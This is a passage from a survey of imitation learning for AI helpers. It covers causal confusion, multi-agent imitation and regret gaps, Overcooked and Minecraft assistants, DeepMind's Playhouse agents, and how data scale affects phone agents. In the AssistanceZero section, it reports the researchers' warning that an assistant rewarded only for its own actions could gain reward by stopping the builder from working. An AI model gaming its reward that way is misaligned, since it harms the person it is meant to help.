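A learner can also fail because it has too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two cloned driving policies. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on. Braking turns the light on, so it stays off until something else makes the car brake.

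They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. Policies that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than policies that didn't. But when driving, they covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common form of this problem, in which the learner repeats its previous action. In the door grid's demonstration of "right" twice and then "stay" 23 times, this rule is correct at 23 of the 24 steps that have a previous action. It misses only the change from walking to waiting, so a helper that learns this rule never stops at the switch. Memory can also help. The simulated robot that assembled a table leg succeeded more often when it saw more past frames, because its expert had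 a memory too.

Recordings of help contain many clues like the brake light, because partners react to the helper. In a handover, the partner may open a hand just as the helper's arm starts to move. A model trained on these recordings could learn to move its arm only when it sees an open hand, and it and the partner would then wait for each other.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset holds the real causes. Ten inputs give 1,024 subsets. Choosing among them requires information that isn't in the recordings, so the program either queries an expert about states where the resulting policies disagree or runs the policies and compares their rewards. The expert method took far fewer queries than DAgger.

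When the expert knows something the learner doesn't, the learner can mistake its own actions for evidence about what the expert knew. In the workshop recordings, a helper holding a hammer always has a partner who wants one. A model trained to copy the helper may pick up a hammer at random, then treat holding it as evidence that the partner wants it. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such mistakes delusions, and shows that they arise when a sequence model, such as a language model, chooses actions by predicting what an expert with hidden information would do next. The model should learn about the task from the results of its actions, such as the partner's frown, not from having taken them. The paper shows that a model can learn this distinction from a teacher who labels the actions the model should have taken. The problem also largely disappears if the observations reveal enough about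 the task and the expert's intentions.

### Imitating every player at once

Engineers can record everyone in the task and copy them all, instead of copying only the helper. MAGAIL, the method that Franzmeyer and colleagues cite for imitation learning, works this way (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018, *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*). It starts from recordings of every player's actions as several experts act together. It also needs an environment to practise in, but no reward and no further answers from the experts.

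It trains a policy $\pi_i$ and a classifier $D_i$ for each player i. The classifier estimates the probability that an action came from the copy rather than the expert, and the policy learns by RL to make that probability low. With $\pi$ for the copies together and $\pi_E$ for the experts, the objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_i\log D_i(s,a_i)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_i\log\big(1-D_i(s,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

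The copies practise together, so each must imitate its expert in states that the other copies helped create. Song and colleagues made separate versions for players whose rewards are shared, opposed, or free to differ in any way.

In one test task, which is similar to the workshop, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal but can't move, so it has to direct a listener that can. The version for shared rewards matched the experts after 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each, while cloning fell well short even with 400. The listener has to rely on the speaker's messages to find the goal, so these recordings include the communication that was missing from the workshop.

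In another task, two-legged robots carry a long plank together. The experts walked on flat ground with heavy weights, while the robots trained to imitate them had to walk on bumpy ground with lighter weights. After ten demonstrations, cloned robots failed 39.8% of the time and MAGAIL's robots failed 26.2% of the time. This is only modest evidence that imitation can carry over to new conditions, because MAGAIL's robots practised on the bumpy ground while the cloned ones learned only from the recordings.

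In all the cooperative tests, each copy played with the same copies it had trained with, so the high scores don't show how well any of them would do with a new partner.

### Value gap and regret gap

Even a perfect copy can behave badly when a partner does something new. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study a coordinator that recommends an action to each player, as a navigation app does for drivers. The coordinator learns from recordings of an expert coordinator. Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be player i's expected total reward when everyone follows coordinator σ, and $J_i(\sigma,\phi)$ the same player's reward when it alone departs from its recommendations according to some rule φ. With $\sigma_E$ for the expert, the value gap is

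$$\max_i\big[J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)\big]$$

and measures how much worse off an obedient player is with the copy than with the expert. The regret of a coordinator is the most that any player could gain by departing from its advice:

$$R(\sigma)=\max_i\max_{\phi}\big[J_i(\sigma,\phi)-J_i(\sigma)\big]$$

The regret gap is $R(\sigma)-R(\sigma_E)$. It equals the value gap when there is only one player, but with more players the value gap can be zero while the regret gap is close to its maximum.

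Tang and colleagues prove this with a small two-player game in which the players share all rewards and have three actions each. At the start, the expert tells both to take action 1, which leads down a path with no rewards. If player 1 takes action 2 instead, the players reach a side room that the expert never visits. In this room, a rewarding path opens if player 1 takes action 2 while player 2 takes action 1. The expert would tell both to take action 3 there, and player 2's action 3 keeps the path closed whatever player 1 does. The copy has no data on the room and happens to tell both to take action 1.

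| | Expert | Perfect copy |
|---|---|---|
| Both players obey | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 takes action 2 twice | 0 | H − 2 |

The copy matches every recorded action, so the value gap is 0. The regret gap is H − 2, or 23 in a game of 25 steps. Unlimited recordings would not reduce this gap, because none of them would include the side room.

A large regret gap means that a player has reason to stop following the advice. It does not necessarily mean that anyone gets hurt, since disobedience in this game is good for both players. The gap arises because the copy's behaviour is arbitrary in any state that only an unexpected move by the partner can reach, and this lesson applies to helpers in general.

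Practising in the environment doesn't solve the problem, because the learner can reach the side room but still can't find out what the expert would have done there. So although inverse RL avoids compounding errors by practising when there is a single player, its guarantee on regret here is no better than cloning's. The guarantees below also require a number u, the largest loss in reward that a departure at one step can cause if the expert's advice applies afterwards. In these guarantees, ε is the error that each method leaves after training.

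| Method | What it needs | Regret gap, at most of order |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning all players' actions together | Expert visits every state with probability at least β | εuH/β |
| MALICE | The same coverage | εuH |
| BLADES | An expert who answers questions | εuH |

MALICE gives more weight to recorded states that would become more common if a player departed from its advice. BLADES, a version of DAgger, makes each player depart in turn and asks the expert about the resulting states. The bounds for both methods look better than the one for cloning partly because their ε measures error after the worst departure, which is harder to make small.

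Neither requirement is easy to meet. The door grid has 870 ways to place two players, so β can be at most 1/870, and a skilled expert will never visit most of these placements. As Tang and colleagues write it, BLADES loops over every allowed departure. A departure rule for the grid assigns one of five actions to each combination of state and recommended action, which gives 5⁴³⁵⁰ possible rules, a number with about 3,000 digits. In practice, engineers would have to guess which few departures matter. Tang and colleagues ran no experiments and left practical versions of both algorithms to later work.

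Later theory has mostly shown where the difficulty lies. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, study players who act independently, without a coordinator. Their experts are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. They prove that a perfect copy of the experts' behaviour is also in equilibrium if the experts visit every state, but can be far from one if they don't. Matching only how often the experts visit each state doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, even if they visit every state. They also discuss a regret bound for multi-agent cloning from Freihaut and colleagues (2025), which depends on a coefficient that is hard to compute and can be infinite.

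Their positive result concerns experts whose actions are best whatever the others do, which game theorists call dominant strategies. With n players and a cloning error of ε, the most a player can gain by deviating is then of order

$$\frac{n\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. Standing on the switch in the original door grid is an action of this kind for the helper, because an open door never hurts a partner who wants the apple. Fetching a hammer is not, since its value depends entirely on the partner. The theorem also needs every player to have a dominant strategy, and whether the partner should bother walking to the door may depend on whether it expects help.

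### Cloned people in Overcooked

If a copied helper is fragile, engineers can instead train a model to imitate the partner from recordings, then train the helper by RL to work with that model. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues tested this method in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for a shared reward of 20. The five kitchens included a cramped one where the cooks easily collided and one where neither cook could serve a soup alone.

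The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They cloned a practice partner from half of the games and a separate test partner from the other half. Some helpers trained by RL with copies of themselves or a population of similar agents, and others trained with the practice partner. The practice partner also served as a helper.

The helpers trained with agents like themselves scored very well together but far worse with the test partner, and they struggled to match even the plain clone. The helper trained with the cloned person did better with the test partner than both. One agent trained with copies of itself used only the top pot, so it waited there for soup while its partner filled the other pot. Another always went the same way round a ring-shaped kitchen and kept colliding with partners who went the other way.

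Sixty people then played with the helpers. The helper trained with the cloned person did significantly better overall. It did best in three kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. The players learned to stay out of the way of an agent that didn't yield, which the clone could not do. This test did not include the plain clone, so the evidence that RL with a cloned partner beats direct imitation comes only from simulation.

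A poor model of the partner can also be worse than none. In one kitchen, a planning program that used the practice partner to predict moves got stuck in loops with the test partner, because it kept predicting moves that the test partner didn't make. The clones also sometimes got stuck, so the researchers added a rule that made them move at random after three steps in the same place.

Each helper was tested in the kitchen where it trained, so the study doesn't show whether this kind of help carries over to a new layout. Carroll and colleagues suggest that an agent trained across arbitrary layouts might have to learn more general conventions, perhaps even without human data, but they didn't try it.

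Later researchers tried to cover more kinds of partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained a helper, CoMeDi, with partners that followed deliberately different conventions. Twenty-five people played with it and three other agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi scored higher than an expert human partner, but this is weak evidence because the p-value was 0.045 and the result comes from a single kitchen. The people followed a variety of conventions, which supports the idea behind the training.

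Training with varied partners helps only if they vary in the ways that matter. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added tomatoes to the game and looked at an agent that had trained with a diverse population of simulated partners. When a human player gathered only tomatoes, the agent still added onions, which made the soups worthless. Its training partners had different styles of play, but apparently none preferred tomatoes.

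Researchers still use clones, models trained to imitate people, as test partners. *BCR-DRL* (2024) uses Carroll and colleagues' clones in three kitchens and cites later studies as evidence that they reproduce human-level coordination there. The original clones scored about as well as an average person in those kitchens, but much worse in the other two. Because these clones don't adapt, testing with them may overstate the advantage of a helper designed for them, as it seems to have done in 2019.

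In *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024), the partner instead supplies the labels during the task. In the simulated chore, a person picks up an object, the robot puts it somewhere, and the person moves it if the place is wrong. Each correction is a ground-truth action from the only person who knows the goal. Newman and colleagues first trained a large network to imitate demonstrations from many simulated people, then used it to initialize a small model that updates after every correction. The small model started out more accurate than one without this setup, and it adapted to preferences that changed over time. It performed about as well as a large network that kept retraining during the task, with far less computation. All the partners were simulated and corrected every mistake, which real people may not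 have the patience to do.

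## Assistants trained on recorded and synthetic help

In most of the Overcooked experiments, both cooks know which dish to make, but an assistant helping someone build a house may have to start before it knows what the house will look like. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) turned this problem into a game in Minecraft, where players build with blocks. The paper compared an assistant that copied a human helper with one that learned by practice and planning, testing both first in simulation and then with real people.

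### A house only the builder can see

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Two players move around, placing and breaking blocks. The builder, the assistant's partner, sees the target house as a transparent blueprint. The assistant sees the blocks and the builder's actions but not the blueprint, and the two can't talk. People designed the target houses freely for an earlier project, and Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible targets at more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

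Both players receive the same reward, which is the decrease in the number of actions needed to finish the house. A correct block adds 1 and an incorrect one subtracts 1, whoever placed it. Some kinds of help require little knowledge of the target house. An assistant can dig out a foundation once it has seen the outline, but it can't add decorations without a good idea of what the builder wants.

The researchers recorded 18 games with five builders. The builder worked alone in nine games, and in the other nine an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the blueprint. Hiding the blueprint avoids the imitation gap that Weihs and colleagues described, because the human helper had no more information about the house than a model trained to imitate them would have.

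### Copying the builder and copying the helper

The first assistant, which Laidlaw and colleagues call the pretrained assistant, works like a code-completion tool. They trained a model to imitate the builders in all 18 games and had it play 10,000 more. They then deleted the blueprints from the recordings of these new games and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. During play, the assistant widens the gaps between its action probabilities, so that an action twice as probable as another becomes about ten times as probable. It therefore tends to act only when it can predict the builder's next action with high confidence.

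The SFT assistant started with most of this network's weights and then learned to copy the human helper in the nine games that had one. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings, tested each in 100 simulated games, and retested the best 20 in 1,000 games each. Badly chosen settings are therefore unlikely to explain its results.

### How realistic is a cloned builder?

AssistanceZero, the alternative to these two assistants, learns by playing with a simulated builder. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated builders by how well they predicted real people's actions and how fast they built alone. The table shows three of them. The loss column gives the average log loss on the actions of people building alone, and the other columns give the percentage of the house completed.

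| Builder | Prediction loss | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Clone | 1.89 | 17 | 41 | 71 |
| Clone with search | 1.98 | 44 | 75 | 91 |
| Real people | – | 42 | 80 | 95 |

AlphaZero is an RL method, known for its success at chess and Go, that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Here it built much faster than people but predicted their actions very badly. Its loss of 6.85 means it typically gave a probability of about 0.1% to the action the person took, while the clone's loss of 1.89 means about 15%. The clone's score is good for a game with over 20,000 possible actions, although only a small share are legal at any moment.

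The clone was the best predictor but built far too slowly, finishing about half as much as a real person in ten minutes. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors, and another of their tests also points to the copycat problem seen in earlier driving experiments. When they stopped showing the clone its own previous action, its prediction loss rose from 1.89 to 2.40, but it built no more slowly and was slightly faster in the first ten minutes, so the previous action had helped it predict recordings but was of little use for building.

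Adding search to the clone largely corrected its speed. The method, called piKL, looks ahead for actions that bring the house closer to completion, while favouring those to which the clone gives high probability. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a balance between these two aims at which the simulated builder worked about as fast as people, so the close match is partly a result of tuning. The small loss in predictive accuracy was worthwhile because assistants that practised with these builders generally did best when paired with other simulated builders. Those that practised with pure RL builders did worst.

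### Planning for a house it has to guess

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero to a game whose goal the player can't see. A network with a memory reads the game so far, h, and produces four outputs:

- for each cell, the probability of each type of block in the finished house;
- the probability of each action the builder might take next;
- a probability for each action of the assistant's own, which tells the search where to look first;
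- an estimate of the reward still to come.

To choose an action, the program simulates what might follow. It picks a possible action for the assistant, draws a likely reply from the builder, and estimates the reward by averaging over its guesses about the house:

$$\hat R=\sum_{\theta}\hat p(\theta\mid h)\,R(s,a^{\text{partner}},a^{\text{helper}};\theta)$$

Here θ is a possible target house. Suppose the network gives a 70% chance that an empty cell should contain stone and a 30% chance that it should stay empty. Placing stone then has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the probabilities were 40% and 60%, the expected reward would be −0.2, and the assistant would usually do better to work elsewhere until the builder's actions gave it more information.

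In training, the program ran 100 such simulations before each action. It then adjusted the network's outputs to match the true house, the builder's actual actions, the search's choices and the rewards that followed. Training lasted about 8.2 million steps, or roughly 5,500 games of the maximum length.

The resulting assistant helped in ways nobody had specifically programmed. In Laidlaw and colleagues' published videos, it waits for the builder to outline a foundation and then digs out the inside, and it continues a roof while the builder works on something else. In one game it builds the walls one block too high. When the builder breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant starts breaking the others.

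### 2.9% and 26%

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with the clone-with-search builder on houses that had not appeared in training. In a separate study, 16 people each built a house once for practice and then four more times: alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper. The order varied between participants, and nobody told them which assistant they were playing with. The last column shows how helpful they rated each assistant, from 1 to 5.

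| Assistant | House completed | Built by assistant | Builder's actions | Rating by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | – | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 2.3% | 240 | – |
| SFT | 90.4% | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | – | 4.0 |

The SFT assistant saved the simulated builder only four actions, which is within the margin of error, while AssistanceZero saved 66, or 27%. Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants rated the SFT assistant 1.7 ± 0.3 and AssistanceZero 3.1 ± 0.4. Only sixteen people took part, but the 90% confidence intervals for these ratings don't overlap. Participants described the SFT assistant as no help at all and were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections.

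### Nine games against eight million steps

Imitation did poorly in these results, but the two methods had very different resources. The SFT assistant learned to help from nine games, while AssistanceZero played millions of steps in a simulator that revealed the true house for training. The researchers didn't test SFT with different numbers of recordings, so the study doesn't show how far 900 games would have narrowed the gap.

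A simulator and the true houses aren't enough by themselves. Laidlaw and colleagues gave both to PPO, a standard RL method, and the basic version built none of the house. Most of its blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to place hardly any. With an added training signal for choosing the right block, and rewards only for the assistant's own actions, the best version built 7.2%. The researchers warn that the second change could be dangerous, because the assistant could earn more reward by stopping the builder from doing the work. AssistanceZero built 27.0% in the same test, which used the plain clone as the builder. Much of its advantage therefore came from learning to predict the house and planning with that prediction.

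The experiment also gives no reason to doubt that supervised learning can produce a good helper. AssistanceZero trained its own policy by supervised learning, using search to supply the target actions in situations the assistant had reached. This is close to DAgger with a planning program as the expert. The search used only the network's guesses about the house, so its labels didn't depend on information the assistant lacked. When Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search, the policy alone still built 27.3% of the house. The SFT assistant used the same kind of network, so it most likely failed because it had too few good labels to learn from.

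AssistanceZero also used imitation, because the builder it practised with was based on a clone. Both methods used the same 18 recordings, which in this game were more useful as information about the builder than as examples of help. The comparison supports following AssistanceZero when an engineer has a few recordings and a good simulator, but it provides little evidence about what to do with thousands of recorded helpers and no simulator.

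The study also leaves out RL from human feedback, which normally follows SFT in the training of chat assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues considered it, but more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and people would struggle to judge whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. All the tests used the same grid and rules as training, so although AssistanceZero handled new houses, and therefore new goals, the study doesn't show how it would do in a different kind of environment.

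### Labels from cooks with known flaws

If recordings of good help are scarce, a program can sometimes generate them. *On the Strengths and Weaknesses of Data for Open-Set Embodied Assistance* (Tambwekar, DeCastro and colleagues, 2026) does this in a version of Overcooked. The assistant watches someone else play, then either names the action that person should take next or gives a sentence of advice.

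The researchers wrote five sets of rules for playing the game, such as always preparing steak before soup. They also added 16 flaws that they could switch on one at a time. For example, one simulated cook doesn't know that dirty dishes need washing, and another forgets where an invisible trip hazard is. Including the version with no flaw, there were 17 types of behaviour. Each combination of rules and behaviour played at most once on each of 450 computer-generated maps. The cooks took a random action 20% of the time, which put them in unusual situations.

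To label a recording, the program takes the cook's last position, switches off the flaw, and notes what the same cook would do next. This produced 27,000 examples of corrective actions without human review. The examples give ground-truth actions for states that a flawed cook reached and that a good cook's demonstrations would mostly leave out.

At five seconds per label, a person could have produced the same number of actions in about 37 hours, so the saving in labour was modest. The labels' accuracy matters more, because a human labeller would have to work out what the cook was trying to do and what was going wrong, whereas the researchers specified both in the program. They could not switch off a real player's flaws in the same way. Tambwekar and colleagues did not test their assistant on recordings of people, and they acknowledge that its usefulness there is unexplored.

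GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, wrote the advice used as training data. It wrote five pieces of advice for each flaw, rephrased them in styles such as urgent or encouraging, and checked whether each version still addressed the flaw. The program attached a randomly chosen version to each of 26,000 recordings, so two cooks with the same flaw could get the same advice even if their games had gone quite differently. In another 20,000 examples, the task was to identify the flaws in two recordings and decide whether they were the same.

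Tambwekar and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama 3 with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and an added image encoder on all three datasets. The assistant predicted the next action from the cook's last ten steps and a separate game the same cook played on a small map. The extra game helps to show which of the five sets of rules the cook follows. Without it, two cooks in the same situation could need different corrections, and nothing in the assistant's input would explain why.

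### New mistakes and new recipes

One test used five flaws that were absent from training. Some closely resembled flaws in the training data. For instance, the assistant had seen cooks who thought it best to serve only soup, and now had to correct one who thought it best to serve only steak. The other test changed the recipes. Training used one menu, with tomato soup and steak with onions, while the new menus included dishes such as soup with chopped onions and steak stew.

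A language model judged whether the advice addressed the known flaw. Corrective actions counted as correct only if they matched the label exactly. With eight possible actions, random guessing would score 12.5%. The table gives success rates in per cent. The models in the last two rows had extra training on ten examples of each new flaw.

| Model | Advice, new flaws | Actions, new flaws | Advice, new recipes | Actions, new recipes |
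|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.0 | 20.4 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o with summaries of the game | 55.7 | 19.8 | 71.1 | 15.8 |
| 8B, no new examples | 34.3 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| 8B with written reasoning, no new examples | 18.1 | 32.6 | 8.8 | 43.3 |
| 1B, ten examples per flaw | 76.6 | 55.7 | 50.9 | 50.8 |
| 8B, ten examples per flaw | 77.8 | 54.6 | 86.0 | 56.7 |

Without new examples, the 8-billion-parameter assistant handled new flaws better than plain GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o's prompt listed the possible flaws. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result doesn't show how the assistant compares with a recent general-purpose model. GPT-4o also gave much better advice when it received a written summary of the game, so it may have understood the mistakes well enough but had trouble following them in a series of images.

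The assistant scored 0% for advice on new recipes, even though its instructions stated the new recipe. Tambwekar and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't work out from the new recipe which mistakes were possible. Another likely reason is that the recipe never changed in training, so the model could do well without using it. Language models trained on Sokoban learned to ignore the names of the commands in the same way. Some of the old advice would also be harmful. In training, chopped onions belong on the steak, but in one new recipe they belong in the soup, and putting them on the steak is the mistake the assistant has to correct. Training on several recipes might have helped, but the researchers didn't try it.

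The same model chose the right action 55.0% of the time on new recipes before seeing any examples of them, and extra training raised this only to 56.7%. All the percentages in this column are multiples of 1/120, which suggests that the test had about 120 cases and that the two scores differ by only two of them. The next action is often a step towards the sink or a turn to face the grill, and these movements probably look much the same whatever the recipe. An assistant can therefore learn useful movements from its training data without understanding what the cook is getting wrong.

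### What ten examples provide

After ten examples per flaw, the 8-billion-parameter model gave suitable advice on new recipes in 86.0% of cases. This is an impressive recovery for a few dozen examples, but they also made the task easier. They contained advice for the same flaws that appeared in the test, so the assistant only had to recognise which of a few known mistakes it was watching, rather than discover one that nobody had described to it. The paper's appendix lists six flaws for the new recipes, so guessing among them would score about 17%. The model had clearly learned to tell them apart, but someone still has to notice each new kind of mistake and collect examples of it.

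The choice of training data also made a large difference. With ten examples per new flaw, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 76.6% for advice on new flaws when trained on all three datasets, and 38.1% when trained only on advice. For corrective actions, the scores were 55.7% and 29.4%. On new recipes, however, training on advice alone gave slightly better advice than training on all three datasets.

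Tambwekar and colleagues then added questions about what happened in a recording, such as whether the player had cleaned a dish. With 54,000 of these examples, the small model's score for advice on new recipes rose from 50.9% to 78.9%, not far below the score of the model eight times its size. When they removed the names of the player's actions from the recordings, the score fell to 46.5%. Adding every set of questions at once gave a score of only 58.8%. Extra examples helped when they taught something the assistant needed for the new task, such as connecting an action with its result, but adding more examples was not enough by itself.

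### DeepMind's Playhouse agents

Several years earlier, DeepMind had tried imitation with far more recorded help. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by the company's Interactive Agents Group, describes 610,608 short games between pairs of people in a simulated playroom. One player asked a question or gave an instruction, such as requesting an object by its colour, and the other responded. The games contained about two years of interaction.

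The group started with imitation because a model without this training succeeds too rarely to learn much from feedback. Developers of language models often run SFT before RL for the same reason. The group's agents did better when they also practised with another learned agent and had extra training objectives than when they were trained by behaviour cloning alone.

The next version, in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), was trained by cloning and by learning to recognise whether an image and a piece of text belonged together. Its training data was 2.94 years of play in a larger environment called the Playhouse. The agent observed its surroundings 3.75 times a second and chose eight movements each time. This was an early form of action chunking, and the agent did worse without it. People who gave it instructions judged it successful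 more than 70% of the time, about three quarters of the human rate. It used over 30,000 times as many recorded games as the SFT assistant in Minecraft. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the Playhouse result is good evidence that a cloned helper can be useful to real people when it has enough data.

Like the Overcooked assistant, the agent had trouble with novelty. It couldn't follow the instruction to "clear" a surface, which was absent from its training data, but after about one hour of demonstrations it did so almost as well as possible. It also learned about a new object, a drum, from less than 12 hours of recordings.

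In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind added human judgements. Raters watched recordings and clicked when the agent made progress or a mistake, producing 5.1 million marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Each episode lasted five minutes, in which the agent could make 9,000 movements. A reward model learned to score a later moment higher than an earlier one if a positive mark lay between them, and lower if the mark was negative. During reinforcement learning, the agent's reward at each step was the change in this score.

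Cloning combined with RL reached 92% of the human success rate according to the paper's text, or 93% according to a figure caption. When the agent had to put one object next to another, further cloning had stopped improving it, and RL roughly doubled its success. A cloned model with more than twice as many parameters did worse than the smaller one with RL. But as in Minecraft, the researchers didn't give the cloned agent a comparable amount of new demonstrations. Their result shows that longer training on the old recordings had stopped helping. The 2021 paper found that agents trained on more recordings performed better, and suggested that collecting still more would help.

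The practice games also limited what RL could teach. DeepMind replayed a person's recorded instructions step by step while the agent acted freely. The recording couldn't respond to anything the agent did, so if the agent asked which of two cups to bring, it got no answer.

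## How performance in new environments grows with demonstrations

The Minecraft and Playhouse assistants faced new houses and new requests, but always in the kind of world where they had trained. A household robot also has to work in homes its developers have never seen, and a phone agent has to use unfamiliar apps. Researchers have measured how well imitation works in new environments and how fast it improves with more demonstrations. The number of demonstrations needed varies enormously. A robot learned to fold towels in new rooms from about 1,600, while one projection for phone agents is 150 million.

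### Holding out whole environments

Suppose a robot learns from demonstrations in ten kitchens. If its developers test it on a random tenth of the recordings, the test covers the same ten kitchens, and a policy that has memorised where the cups are in each one will do well. To find out whether the skill carries over to new kitchens, they have to reserve whole kitchens for testing.

They also have to decide whether to collect more demonstrations in each kitchen, add more kitchens, or add more kinds of cup. If all three increase together, nobody can tell which one helped, so a good experiment changes one at a time. In the door grid, a thousand recordings of the original layout contain only one switch position, while thirty recordings of different layouts could contain thirty.

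The results often follow a power law. If E is the error that remains in new environments and M is the number of training environments, then

$$E=\beta M^{-\alpha}$$

where researchers find the constants β and α by fitting a curve to their results. Multiplying M by $2^{1/\alpha}$ halves the error. Suppose β is 1 and α is 0.5. With 16 environments the error is 0.25, and each halving takes four times as many, so it falls to 0.125 with 64 and to 0.0625 with 256. If α is only 0.2, each halving takes 32 times as many. Developers can use such a curve to estimate the cost of the next improvement, as long as it keeps its shape beyond the measured range.

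### Fifteen thousand phone tasks

In *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) asked whether fine-tuning on demonstrations alone could produce a reliable phone agent. Over a year, 20 annotators recorded 15,283 everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, in 833 Android apps. The average task took 5.5 steps. Before each step, the annotator typed a short description of it, such as "set the hours to 6". The dataset, AndroidControl, therefore has instructions for each task and each step. An agent given the step instructions mostly has to find the right button, while one given only the overall goal also has to plan.

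The researchers fine-tuned a language model, PaLM 2S, on between 5 and 13,604 demonstrations and measured the percentage of steps on which it chose the right next action. One test used the same mix of apps and tasks as the training data. Three others used apps, tasks or categories of app that were not in that data. Accuracy was nearly the same on these three, so the table gives their average under "new".

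| Training demonstrations | Overall goal, familiar | Overall goal, new | Step instructions, familiar | Step instructions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9 | 25.7 | 55.7 | 56.6 |
| 100 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| 1,000 | 57.6 | 51.0 | 72.3 | 70.5 |
| 10,000 | 69.6 | 57.8 | 81.9 | 75.8 |
| 13,604 | 70.8 | 58.5 | 83.2 | 77.5 |

With 100 demonstrations or fewer, agents did almost as well on new apps and tasks as on familiar ones. With more demonstrations, a gap opened between the two, so a lot of what the agents learned from the additional demonstrations applied only to the apps and tasks in them. The gap was about twice as wide for agents given only the overall goal as for agents told what to do at each step. The sequence of screens that leads to a goal varies more from app to app than pressing a named button does.

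These percentages are for single steps, and an agent finishes a smaller share of whole tasks because one wrong step can ruin a task. If steps succeed independently, an agent that gets 70.8% of them right finishes about 18% of five-step tasks, and one that gets 58.5% right finishes about 7%. To finish 95% of five-step tasks, an agent must get 99% of steps right. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, and they extended these trends to estimate how many demonstrations an agent would need.

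| Target | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of steps, with step instructions | 500,000 or 1 million | 10 million |
| 95% of steps, with the overall goal | 1 million | 60 million |
| 95% of five-step tasks, with the overall goal | 2 million | 150 million |

The first entry has two values because the paper gives one in its analysis and the other in its conclusion. AndroidControl's annotators produced about 760 demonstrations each in the year. At that pace, 2 million demonstrations would take about 2,600 person-years, and 150 million would take about 196,000. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may be a viable but expensive way to get good performance within the training domain, and that it may not be enough for whole tasks outside it. This result is the closest to a direct measurement of what Franzmeyer and colleagues claimed in 2021, and it supports their claim.

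The largest estimate is uncertain, though, because it extends a line to 11,000 times as many demonstrations as the researchers had, and a small change in the line's slope would change the estimate greatly. Between 1,000 and 10,000 demonstrations, step accuracy in new apps and tasks rose by 6.8 points when the model was given the overall goal. If every further tenfold increase added only that much, getting 95% of steps right would take about 3 billion demonstrations instead of 60 million.

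The estimates could also be too high. They assume the agent never recovers from a mistake, and the test gave no credit for reaching the same goal by a different route. The researchers fine-tuned only one model, which read a text description of the screen instead of looking at it, and a stronger model might need far fewer demonstrations. They also drew demonstrations at random, so the number of apps grew along with the number of demonstrations. The same number of demonstrations spread over ten times as many apps might have led to better performance in new environments, but the study can't show this.

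### Phone and computer agents in 2026

Phone agents have improved far faster than these projections suggest, though not through imitation alone. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's MAI-UI team, reports that its agent completed 92.2% of more than 400 tasks on real phones, across over 100 apps. The same agent scored 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, but completed only 13.9% of the tasks in the harder OSWorld-v2.

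The team trained the agent with both SFT and online RL, running about 10,000 simulated environments at once for the RL, so these scores don't show how much the demonstrations contributed. The team also built the phone benchmark itself and used the same bank of real phones for training and testing, so the 92.2% is not a clean measure of performance in unseen apps. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, scored 85.4% on the same test, so large-scale general training may account for much of the ability.

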